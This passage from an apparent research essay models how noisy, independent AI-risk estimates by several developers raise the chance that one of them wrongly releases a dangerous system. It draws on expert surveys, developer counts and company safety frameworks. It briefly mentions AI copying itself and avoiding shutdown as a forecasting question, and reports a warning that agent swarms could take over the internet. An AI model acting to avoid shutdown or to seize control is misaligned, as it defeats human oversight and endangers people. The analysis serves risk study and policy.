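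Developers don't know the true value of the system, so they can't tell which row of the table applies to them. But the threshold has to rise less when the original gap is wider. For twelve developers, the rise is 1.59σ at a gap of zero, 1.19σ at 1, 0.89σ at 2 and 0.69σ at 3. A rise of 1.59σ is therefore enough for any system that falls short of the original threshold. It also blocks some systems that should be released, so finding the threshold that is best for everyone takes a separate calculation.

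The adjustment also fails if even one developer ignores it. At an original gap of 1, a developer who keeps the old threshold has a 15.9% chance of going ahead wrongly, which is already the limit for the whole group. If the other eleven use a gap of 2.19, the chance that at least one of the twelve goes ahead wrongly is 28%.

### Why the expected maximum is not enough

At least one developer can cross the threshold even when the expected maximum m_N is smaller than the gap. For twelve developers m_N is 1.63, so at a gap of 2 the most optimistic estimate falls short of the threshold by 0.37σ on average. At least one developer still crosses it 24% of the time. The largest error has a standard deviation of about 0.57σ by the formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues, so the gap is only about two-thirds of a standard deviation above its average.

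Two groups of developers can have the same expected excess but very different chances of a wrongful release. Five developers whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 produce a top estimate that is 1.16 too high on average, and so do two developers whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.06. If the threshold is 3 above the true value, the top estimate crosses it 0.67% of the time with the five developers and 14% of the time with the two, because the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the true value for the five but only 1.46 for the two.

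P is exactly 50% when the gap equals the median of the largest error. When the gap equals the mean, m_N, P is 47% for both 12 and 22 developers. DasGupta and colleagues prove that N(1 − Φ(m_N)) approaches 0.561 as N grows, so P at this gap falls towards 1 − e^(−0.561), or about 43%.

### When nobody knows the gap

Every figure so far is for a given gap. If we assume a distribution of true values across initiatives, we can average over the gap. Bostrom and colleagues, in their work on better thresholds, assume that true values are normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the noise. Half of all initiatives are then harmful, and the average has a simple exact form.

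Nobody acts when all N errors are below −V*. Under this assumption −V* follows the same distribution as the errors, so it is simply one more draw, and nobody acts when it is the largest of N + 1 draws. That happens with probability 1/(N + 1). In a few of those cases V* is positive and the group misses something good, which requires all N + 1 draws to be negative. Removing these cases, and dividing by the half of initiatives that are harmful, gives

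P(someone acts, given that V* is negative) = 1 − 2(1 − 2^(−(N+1))) / (N + 1)

The chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead is 25% with one developer, 67% with five, 85% with twelve and 91% with 22. With 22 developers, 48% of the systems that someone releases are harmful, compared with 50% if every system were released without assessment. The developers' judgments therefore barely reduce the share of released systems that are harmful.

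These figures are high because, under the assumption, about two-thirds of harmful systems are less than one standard deviation below the threshold. If true values vary three times as widely as the errors, the chance falls to about 10% for one developer and 30% for five.

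## How widely do estimates of AI risk vary, and how much of that is error?

The formulas measure errors in units of σ, the noise in developers' estimates, so to calculate a probability of catastrophe we need a value for σ and a scale on which to measure it. Published estimates of AI risk are the obvious source. They disagree enormously, but much of that disagreement is not error in the model's sense, and errors shared by all the estimates don't show up as disagreement.

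### The log-odds scale

In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The mean was 34%, the median 25% and the standard deviation 24 percentage points. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about 8% of the estimates below zero, which is impossible for a probability. The problem gets worse for smaller risks. If the true probability is 2% and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about one estimate in six would be negative.

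Percentage points are also a poor measure of disagreement about small risks. Estimates of 1% and 6% differ by a factor of six, while two people who estimate 50% and 55% nearly agree.

Log-odds avoid both problems. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

L = ln(p/(1−p))

As p goes from 0 to 1, L goes from minus infinity to infinity, so we can add a normal error of any size to L and convert the result back to a valid probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

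| Probability | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.9 | −4.6 | −3.9 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. For small risks the odds are almost equal to the probability, so an error of one unit makes the estimate too high or too low by a factor of roughly 2.7. An error of a factor of ten is about 2.3 units.

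Higher estimates in the model are more optimistic, so they correspond to −L, the log-odds that the catastrophe does not happen, rather than L, the log-odds that it does. A developer's estimate is the true value of −L plus a normal error, and σ is the same for L and −L.

Errors that average zero in log-odds do not average zero in probability. If the true probability is 10% and σ is 1, half of all estimates fall below 10%, but the mean estimate is about 13%, because an upward error in log-odds moves the probability further than an equal downward error. This partly explains why the mean of the 59 answers exceeds their median.

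In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI helps cyber attackers. As the tasks behind the estimates became harder, the experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, but not about probabilities, perhaps because probabilities must fall between 0% and 100%. Converting probabilities to log-odds removes those limits from the arithmetic, but people still answer in percentages.

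### From percentiles to a standard deviation

Surveys often report quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean, or 1.349 apart. The spread between people, which we can call s to keep it apart from σ, is therefore

s = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / 1.349

with both quartiles in log-odds. The middle half of the 59 answers from the summit ran from 14% to 50%. In log-odds these are −1.82 and 0, so s is 1.82/1.349, or about 1.35. For the 5th and 95th percentiles the divisor is 3.29.

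The range of the answers provides a check on s. The highest and lowest of 59 normal draws are, on average, 4.62 standard deviations apart. The actual answers ran from 5% to 95%, or 5.9 in log-odds, which implies an s of 1.27. The normal curve fits less well near the top, where nine respondents gave 70% or more but a curve centred on the median predicts four or five.

These respondents are far from representative of informed opinion. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, so the summit's estimates probably have a higher median and a narrower spread than those of AI experts in general.

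### What wider groups of experts estimate

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a broader group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The experts estimated, for two scenarios, the probability that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

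| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians show the centre of opinion but don't measure σ. An older study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is more useful for the spread in a mixed group. It ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

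Individual answers differed far more than these medians did. Among experts and superforecasters together, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. These are 13.3 apart in log-odds, which gives an s of about 4, three times the figure for the summit. This calculation excludes seven people who answered exactly zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

An s of 4 is a poor guide to the noise that matters for a decision, because much of that spread comes from very low answers. Moving from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-odds, yet a developer that tolerates a 1% risk would go ahead at either figure. People also struggle to judge such small probabilities. In a side experiment, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when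 people answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

### How little discussion helped

The tournament's 169 forecasters had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. Even so, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that their forecasts converged very little after months of debate, and that they disagreed most about AI.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, made up of 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They spent eight weeks reading, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover for at least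 a million years.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

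The participants also didn't expect to settle the matter soon. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than the spread in any ordinary population. As with these groups, sharing arguments may not bring AI developers' estimates closer together, even if they spend many hours on it.

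### What heads of AI companies have said

The best-known figure came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he put the probability of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at between 10% and 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the probability of doom at around 20%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios round-up from September 2026.

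Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 30 July 2026 a reporter asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He answered "very low" and gave no number or range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). The two statements are consistent, since the greatest of several threats can still be unlikely.

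In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who remained at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the 10% applies if proper safeguards are missing. The overall risk could therefore be much lower than 10%.

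A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. That weekend, Altman wrote that development should be slower than it could be. These judgments about pace can't replace a probability estimate.

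A σ calculated from the chief executives' estimates depends almost entirely on what "very low" means. In log-odds, using the midpoint of Amodei's range and Musk's 20%, the standard deviation of the three estimates is 0.8 if Altman meant 5% and 1.8 if he meant 1%. Public figures may also be shaping their answers for investors, regulators or staff. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

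### Why disagreement is not the same as error

An estimate's error is its distance from the true value, which here is itself a probability. We can take the true value to be the probability that a flawless assessor would give on all the available evidence. Nobody can look that up, and whether or not AI causes a catastrophe, the outcome won't reveal whether 5% or 20% was the right estimate beforehand. We therefore can't measure σ directly.

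Surveys measure something else. Each answer has four parts:

answer = true value + shared error + individual error + difference in the question

Everyone has the same true value and the same shared error, so neither affects the spread. If individual errors are independent of the differences in how people read the question, then

s² = variance of individual errors + variance from differences in the question

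The spread thus overstates σ when people answer different questions, and understates it when they are wrong together.

**Definitions.** In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The same panel's median for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 5% under rapid progress, which is 3.4 lower in log-odds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), another study published in June 2026, used an intermediate definition, under which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The 272 international experts it consulted considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years if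 nobody acts to reduce them (University of Queensland, 2026). LEAP's median for its much deadlier catastrophe by 2030 was 1% at most.

Even a precise definition leaves room for interpretation. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe when AI is only one of several causes, and some argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster. In the summit survey, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Public statements about "doom" are even less precise. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

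**Time spans and conditions.** Under rapid progress, the median LEAP expert's answer is 2.4 higher in log-odds for 2100 than for 2030, even though the definition is the same. The answers for 2100 differ by 1.7 between slow and rapid progress. If half the respondents to a survey assumed slow progress and half assumed rapid progress, without saying so, this alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.85. If the summit's s of 1.35 included that much variation, the remaining standard deviation would be √(1.35² − 0.85²), or about 1.05.

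Much of the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration disappeared when the question changed. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 5.3 for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. At least one group is badly wrong about the date, but this large disagreement is more about timing than about whether AI is dangerous.

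For their priors, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. If there is one right answer on the evidence, such differences should count towards σ, since a developer whose prior leads it to underestimate the danger will release the system, just as one that misreads a test will. These errors persist, however, so the same developer is likely to be the optimist each time. Someone who thinks several priors are equally reasonable would say that there is no single true value and that s overstates σ.

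**Values.** Two developers may agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether the benefits justify it. Their action thresholds differ, and adding that difference to σ would treat a moral disagreement as a factual error. Values can also affect the probabilities people give, for instance when they decide which futures count as doom, and this inflates s. Surveys of probabilities don't measure disagreement about thresholds, which can also lead one developer to release a system that the others would not.

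If every respondent were too optimistic by the same amount, the survey results would not show it. Such a shared error is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, even though they disagreed widely among themselves. LEAP's medians suggest that if a whole panel wrongly expected slow progress, its estimates for 2100 would be too low by about 1.7 in log-odds, and this error would not affect s. The effect of shared errors on the most optimistic estimate must be calculated separately.

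Near-term track records also give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall.

Single-number answers also don't show how unsure each expert is. An expert who would give a wide range if asked accepts that their central estimate may be far from the truth. The spread of central estimates alone could therefore understate the errors, even those that differ from one expert to another.

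### Three values for illustration

A developer's decision should also be less noisy than a survey answer because it concerns a particular system, for which there are test results, over a limited period. The two questions can have very different answers. Hubinger, for example, thinks current risks are low but that the risk over a decade exceeds 10%. A company can also draw on many people's judgments, whose individual errors partly cancel. But colleagues share training, data and incentives, so a large staff may add less independent judgment than its size suggests.

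The calculations below use σ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in log-odds. These values are assumptions chosen to be consistent with the evidence, but no survey has measured them. The lowest suits developers that assess the same system with good tests and the same definition of catastrophe. The middle value is close to the summit's spread after the illustrative correction for assumptions about progress. The highest is slightly above the uncorrected spread, to allow for the narrow range of people at the summit.

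If the true probability of catastrophe is 10%, the three values imply these ranges for a single developer's estimate:

| σ | Two-thirds of estimates | Nine in ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% to 15% | 5% to 20% |
| 1 | 4% to 23% | 2% to 37% |
| 1.5 | 2% to 33% | 1% to 57% |

Values outside this range are possible. Developers with nearly identical evidence and methods might differ by less than 0.5, and the tournament's spread of 4 shows how far apart people can be on a question with hardly any data. For a release decision, assessments with a σ of 4 would hardly be worth making, because one developer in six would put a true risk of 10% below 0.2%, and another one in six would put it above 85%.

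## What do the formulas give for the number of AI developers there are?

N is the number of developers able to take an action alone, so it depends on the action. Only a few companies could release a system more capable than any existing one, but a great many people could remove the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download. The calculations below use values of N of 3, 5, 12, 22 and 100.

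### Counting the developers

A common count of the companies with the strongest models is three. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the primary frontier companies. The scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also has three.

Adding Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) makes five. The research group Epoch AI believes these five had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, because the group knows that part of the industry best. It adds that developers with less computing power, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, can still compete on capability.

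For a wider group, we can count the developers of the largest models. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They come from 12 developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The list ends in mid-2025, and many of its compute estimates are rough because Epoch AI often had to infer them from a model's test scores. It also leaves out 22 models that were probably below that level but might not have been.

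In October 2026, a report featured on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* examined China's six leading AI firms. Adding the five American developers gives 11. Some names differ from the earlier count, but the total is nearly the same, so 12 is still a reasonable figure.

The largest count of named organisations comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page about a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act. In September 2026 it named 21 signatories. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and including it brings the total to 22. Many of the 22 are not frontier developers, and the Commission expects the safety chapter to concern only a small number of companies. Meta and the Chinese laboratories are missing. Five of the 22 are also among Epoch AI's 12, so the two lists together contain 29 organisations.

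The figure of 100 is an illustrative number of groups with the skill to modify an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. If other capabilities spread as fast, an action that three companies can take in spring may be possible for a hundred groups by winter.

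It is less clear how N will change for the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But it projected only 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest, or 3 and 56 in its two alternative scenarios. One company may train several of these models, so the number of companies at the frontier could stay in single figures even while the number above any fixed level of computing power grows quickly.

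### The most optimistic estimate when the true risk is 10%

Suppose that releasing a certain system carries a true 10% probability of catastrophe, the low end of the ranges that Amodei and Hinton have given for broader questions. Let σ be 1 in log-odds, the middle of the three illustrative values. For five developers the calculation has three steps:

1. The log-odds of 10% are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197.
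2. The largest of five errors averages 1.163σ. Optimism lowers the estimate of risk, so the most optimistic estimate averages −2.197 − 1.163 = −3.360.
3. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^3.360), or 3.4%.

The other cases differ only in m_N and σ:

| Typical lowest estimate of a 10% risk | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
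| σ = 1 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| σ = 1.5 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

With σ = 1, the most optimistic of three developers typically puts the risk at a little under half its true value, and the most optimistic of twelve at about a fifth. The lowest estimate is typically lower among three developers with σ = 1.5 than among five with σ = 1.

The most optimistic developer's estimate of the odds of catastrophe is typically the true odds divided by e^(σm_N). With σ = 1, this factor is 3.2 for five developers, 5.1 for twelve and 12 for a hundred, whatever the true risk. If the true risk were 25%, the typical lowest estimate among five developers would be 9.4%, so the most optimistic of them would take the system to be roughly the kind we have just assumed.

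These percentages are expected log-odds converted back into probabilities, not average probabilities. If five developers assessed many such systems, the lowest probability would average 4.0% rather than 3.4%. The average is higher for the same reason as with a single developer's estimates. Converting the median log-odds gives the median probability, which is 3.5% for the lowest estimate, so 3.4% describes a typical case fairly well. Individual cases can be far from typical, though, and the lowest of the five estimates falls between 1.1% and 8.9% nine times in ten.

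### Adding a threshold of 1%

Now suppose that every developer goes ahead if its own estimate of the risk is below 1%. This is an assumed figure too. The odds of a 10% risk are 1 to 9 and those of a 1% risk are 1 to 99, which is a ratio of 11. The gap in units of σ is therefore

z = ln(11)/σ = 2.40/σ

With σ = 1, a single developer's estimate falls below 1% with probability 1 − Φ(2.40), or 0.82%. The formula for at least one of N then gives the middle row of this table:

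| Chance that someone goes ahead | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| σ = 1 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 17% | 56% |
| σ = 1.5 | 16% | 25% | 49% | 71% | over 99% |

If developers' risk estimates have a σ of 0.5, the number of developers hardly matters. Even with a hundred, the chance that at least one wrongly releases the system is only about 1 in 12,000. With a σ of 1.5, three developers are enough to raise that chance to about 1 in 6.

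With five developers and σ = 1, the chance of release is 4.1%. Raising σ to 1.5 increases it to 25%, while raising the number of developers to twelve increases it only to 9.5%. With σ still at 1, it would take about 34 developers to reach 25%, and a hundred would push the chance higher than that. Counting everyone on Epoch AI's list instead of only the five largest American companies changes the result less than switching between two values of σ that the evidence can't distinguish.

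The number of developers is also known far better than σ. Whether the list includes disputed cases such as Aramco or Inflection changes the result by about a percentage point. Nobody has measured σ for a release decision, and its plausible values give results ranging from a negligible danger to a likely disaster. The calculation also treats the developers' errors as independent. Developers who share information will behave like a smaller group, which lowers the effective N.

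### Other true risks and other thresholds

A second value for the true risk, 25%, comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper takes most of its starting numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The paper treats 75% as the top of a range and 25% as a lower case. In the lower case, a government cap on risk, enforced through outside assessments of each company, would cut the probability to 10%. These probabilities are scenario inputs for a whole period of development, not estimates for any one system.

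We can take 5% as a second threshold. A developer might accept that much risk if it expected very large benefits or thought that waiting was also dangerous.

| True risk | Threshold | σ | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.5 | 16% | 25% | 49% | 71% |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | 54% | 72% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5 | 67% | 84% | 99% | over 99% |
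| 25% | 1% | 1 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.52% |
| 25% | 1% | 1.5 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 5% | 1 | 9.4% | 15% | 33% | 52% |
| 25% | 5% | 1.5 | 29% | 44% | 75% | 92% |

With five developers and σ = 1, relaxing the threshold from 1% to 5% raises the chance that someone releases the 10% system from 4.1% to 72%. At the 5% threshold, extra developers also increase the chance more than extra noise does, which reverses the earlier comparison. Raising σ to 1.5 brings the chance to 84%, whereas going to twelve developers brings it to 95%. When the true risk is only about twice the threshold, each developer is already fairly likely to err, so adding developers has the larger effect. Noise has the larger effect when the true risk is far above the threshold and a wrongful release needs an unusually large error.

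If developers judge both equally well, a system with a true risk of 25% is much less likely to be released than one with a true risk of 10%. But a more capable system could well be harder to assess. If σ is 1 for the 10% system and 1.5 for the 25% system, twelve developers with a threshold of 1% release the first 9.5% of the time and the second 11%, so the more dangerous system is slightly more likely to be released. At a true risk of 75%, the top of the paper's range, three developers with a 1% threshold would release the system about once in 4,500 cases even if σ were 1.5.

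We can also turn the question round and ask how dangerous a system must be before the group is as likely as not to hold back. For one developer with a 1% threshold the answer is 1%, whatever σ is. For several it is higher:

| True risk at which release has a 50% chance (threshold 1%) | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 12 | N = 22 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
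| σ = 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 11% |
| σ = 1.5 | 3.3% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 14% | 29% |

With σ = 1, twelve developers who each require a risk below 1% therefore behave roughly like one developer who requires a risk below 4.7%. The comparison is loose, because the group also makes fewer overly cautious mistakes. For small risks, the ratio between these two thresholds is the same whatever threshold the twelve use. If they all lowered theirs to 0.1%, a system with a true risk of just under 0.5% would have an even chance of release.

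### From a wrongful release to a catastrophe

A wrongful release is not yet a catastrophe. If somebody releases the 10% system, nothing terrible happens nine times in ten. To get the probability of disaster before anybody has decided, we multiply the chance of release by the true risk, counting the danger once even if several developers go ahead. For twelve developers with σ = 1 and a threshold of 1%:

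| True risk | Chance that someone goes ahead | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 0.28% | 0.07% |

Like the average loss in the 2016 model, the chance of catastrophe is highest for moderately bad systems. It peaks at about 2.5%, when the true risk is near 4%. With σ = 1.5, it peaks at about 5%, when the true risk is near 9%. In both cases, a group can impose a risk several times larger than 1% even if every member follows a rule of refusing to accept a 1% risk.

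The systems near the peak also deserve the most worry. Public discussion tends to focus on systems that are very likely to cause a disaster, but the developers in this model mostly recognise those. This conclusion holds only if σ doesn't grow with the danger.

### What level of risk do developers say they would accept?

No developer appears to have published a probability of catastrophe below which it would go ahead. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Many have since published safety frameworks, but their thresholds are mostly qualitative or concern what a model can do.

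The most detailed check comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. (Only six of these companies are among the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list of large models.) None of the twelve expressed its tolerance for risk as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had set that tolerance. Some did give numbers for severity:

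- OpenAI counted harm as severe if thousands of people died or were gravely injured, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.
- xAI set a line for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but had no equivalent for losing control of an AI system.
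- Meta described the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and wrote of reducing risk to "moderate levels".
- Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase, and expressly attached no acceptance criteria to the risk of misaligned AI.

In the model's terms, these companies have described the catastrophe but not the threshold. California and New York law does much the same. Anterola and colleagues note that both states define a catastrophic risk by its size, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

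OpenAI and Anthropic also set numerical thresholds for the pace of AI research. OpenAI's framework has a level for AI that achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has a threshold for a doubling of the rate of progress. Crossing either threshold calls for stronger precautions, but neither company has said what probability of catastrophe its threshold corresponds to.

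Anthropic's policy recommends that AI developers make a "strong argument" about catastrophic risk, for example that systems working in high-stakes settings will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it unilaterally. For its own models, it promises regular reports on the remaining risk and on whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide. This kind of threshold may well differ between systems, since a more useful model can justify more risk.

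Anthropic also writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. This difference is at least part of the disagreement σ is supposed to measure.

The company also states its published conclusions in words. Although Anthropic (2026) describes its risk reports as documents that quantify risk, it rated the overall risk of misaligned behaviour in a spring 2026 report as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Readers can tell that the estimate went up, but not whether it went from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 3%, or at what rating Anthropic would stop.

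In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, says that all such policies aim to keep risk at an acceptable level. In a footnote to an earlier edition, METR (2025) wrote that there was no consensus on what level is acceptable. Some other industries have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation standard of at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Those industries had decades of accidents and operating data to work from, but AI developers have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

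A numerical threshold would not remove the curse. If twelve developers with σ = 1 borrowed the nuclear figure and applied it to each release, a system with a true risk of about 1 in 2,000 would still have an even chance of being released by at least one of them. A numerical threshold would, however, make it possible to check whether the developers are using the same standard, which vague wording conceals.

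Suppose all five developers promise to release only systems whose risk is "low". Four take this to mean below 1%, and the fifth takes it to mean below 5%. With a true risk of 10% and σ = 1, the chance that at least one of the four wrongly releases the system is 3.3%, while the chance that the fifth does is 23%. The chance that at least one of the five releases it is 25%, compared with 4.1% if they had all meant 1%. Raising everyone's σ to 1.5 while keeping all five thresholds at 1% would also increase the chance to 25%.

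Some companies also judge risk relative to what others have already done. Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. If developers apply such a clause only after a first release, it doesn't change the chance of that release, but it makes a second and third more likely. The tables above count only the first release.

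Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed them. For cyberattacks, they express the threshold as expected additional harm per year, but stress that their inputs are illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin for a defensible number. In the example with five developers, a common 1% threshold would bring the chance of a wrongful release back down from 25% to 4.1%. If the shared measurements also reduced σ from 1 to 0.5, the chance would fall to about 1 in 250,000, provided the errors remained independent. Independence is less plausible once every developer uses the same tests.

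## What changes if the estimates are correlated or unequal in quality?

AI developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so when one underestimates a danger, others are likely to underestimate it too. The calculations so far assume instead that their errors are independent. They also assume that every developer has the same noise and no bias of its own, although some companies surely assess risk better than others. Correlation lowers the chance of a wrongful release if the total noise stays the same, but a few poor assessors can raise that chance a lot.

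### Shared and private errors

The simplest model splits each error into two parts. One part, C, is the same for everybody, for instance because a published test misses a dangerous capability. The other, E_i, belongs to developer i alone. C and all the E_i are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and

error of developer i = σ(√ρ · C + √(1−ρ) · E_i)

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so each error still has standard deviation σ. The shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and ρ is also the correlation between any two developers' errors. The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1, in which case having N developers is equivalent to having one.

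The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount, so the most optimistic developer is simply the one with the largest private error. With M for the largest of the E_i,

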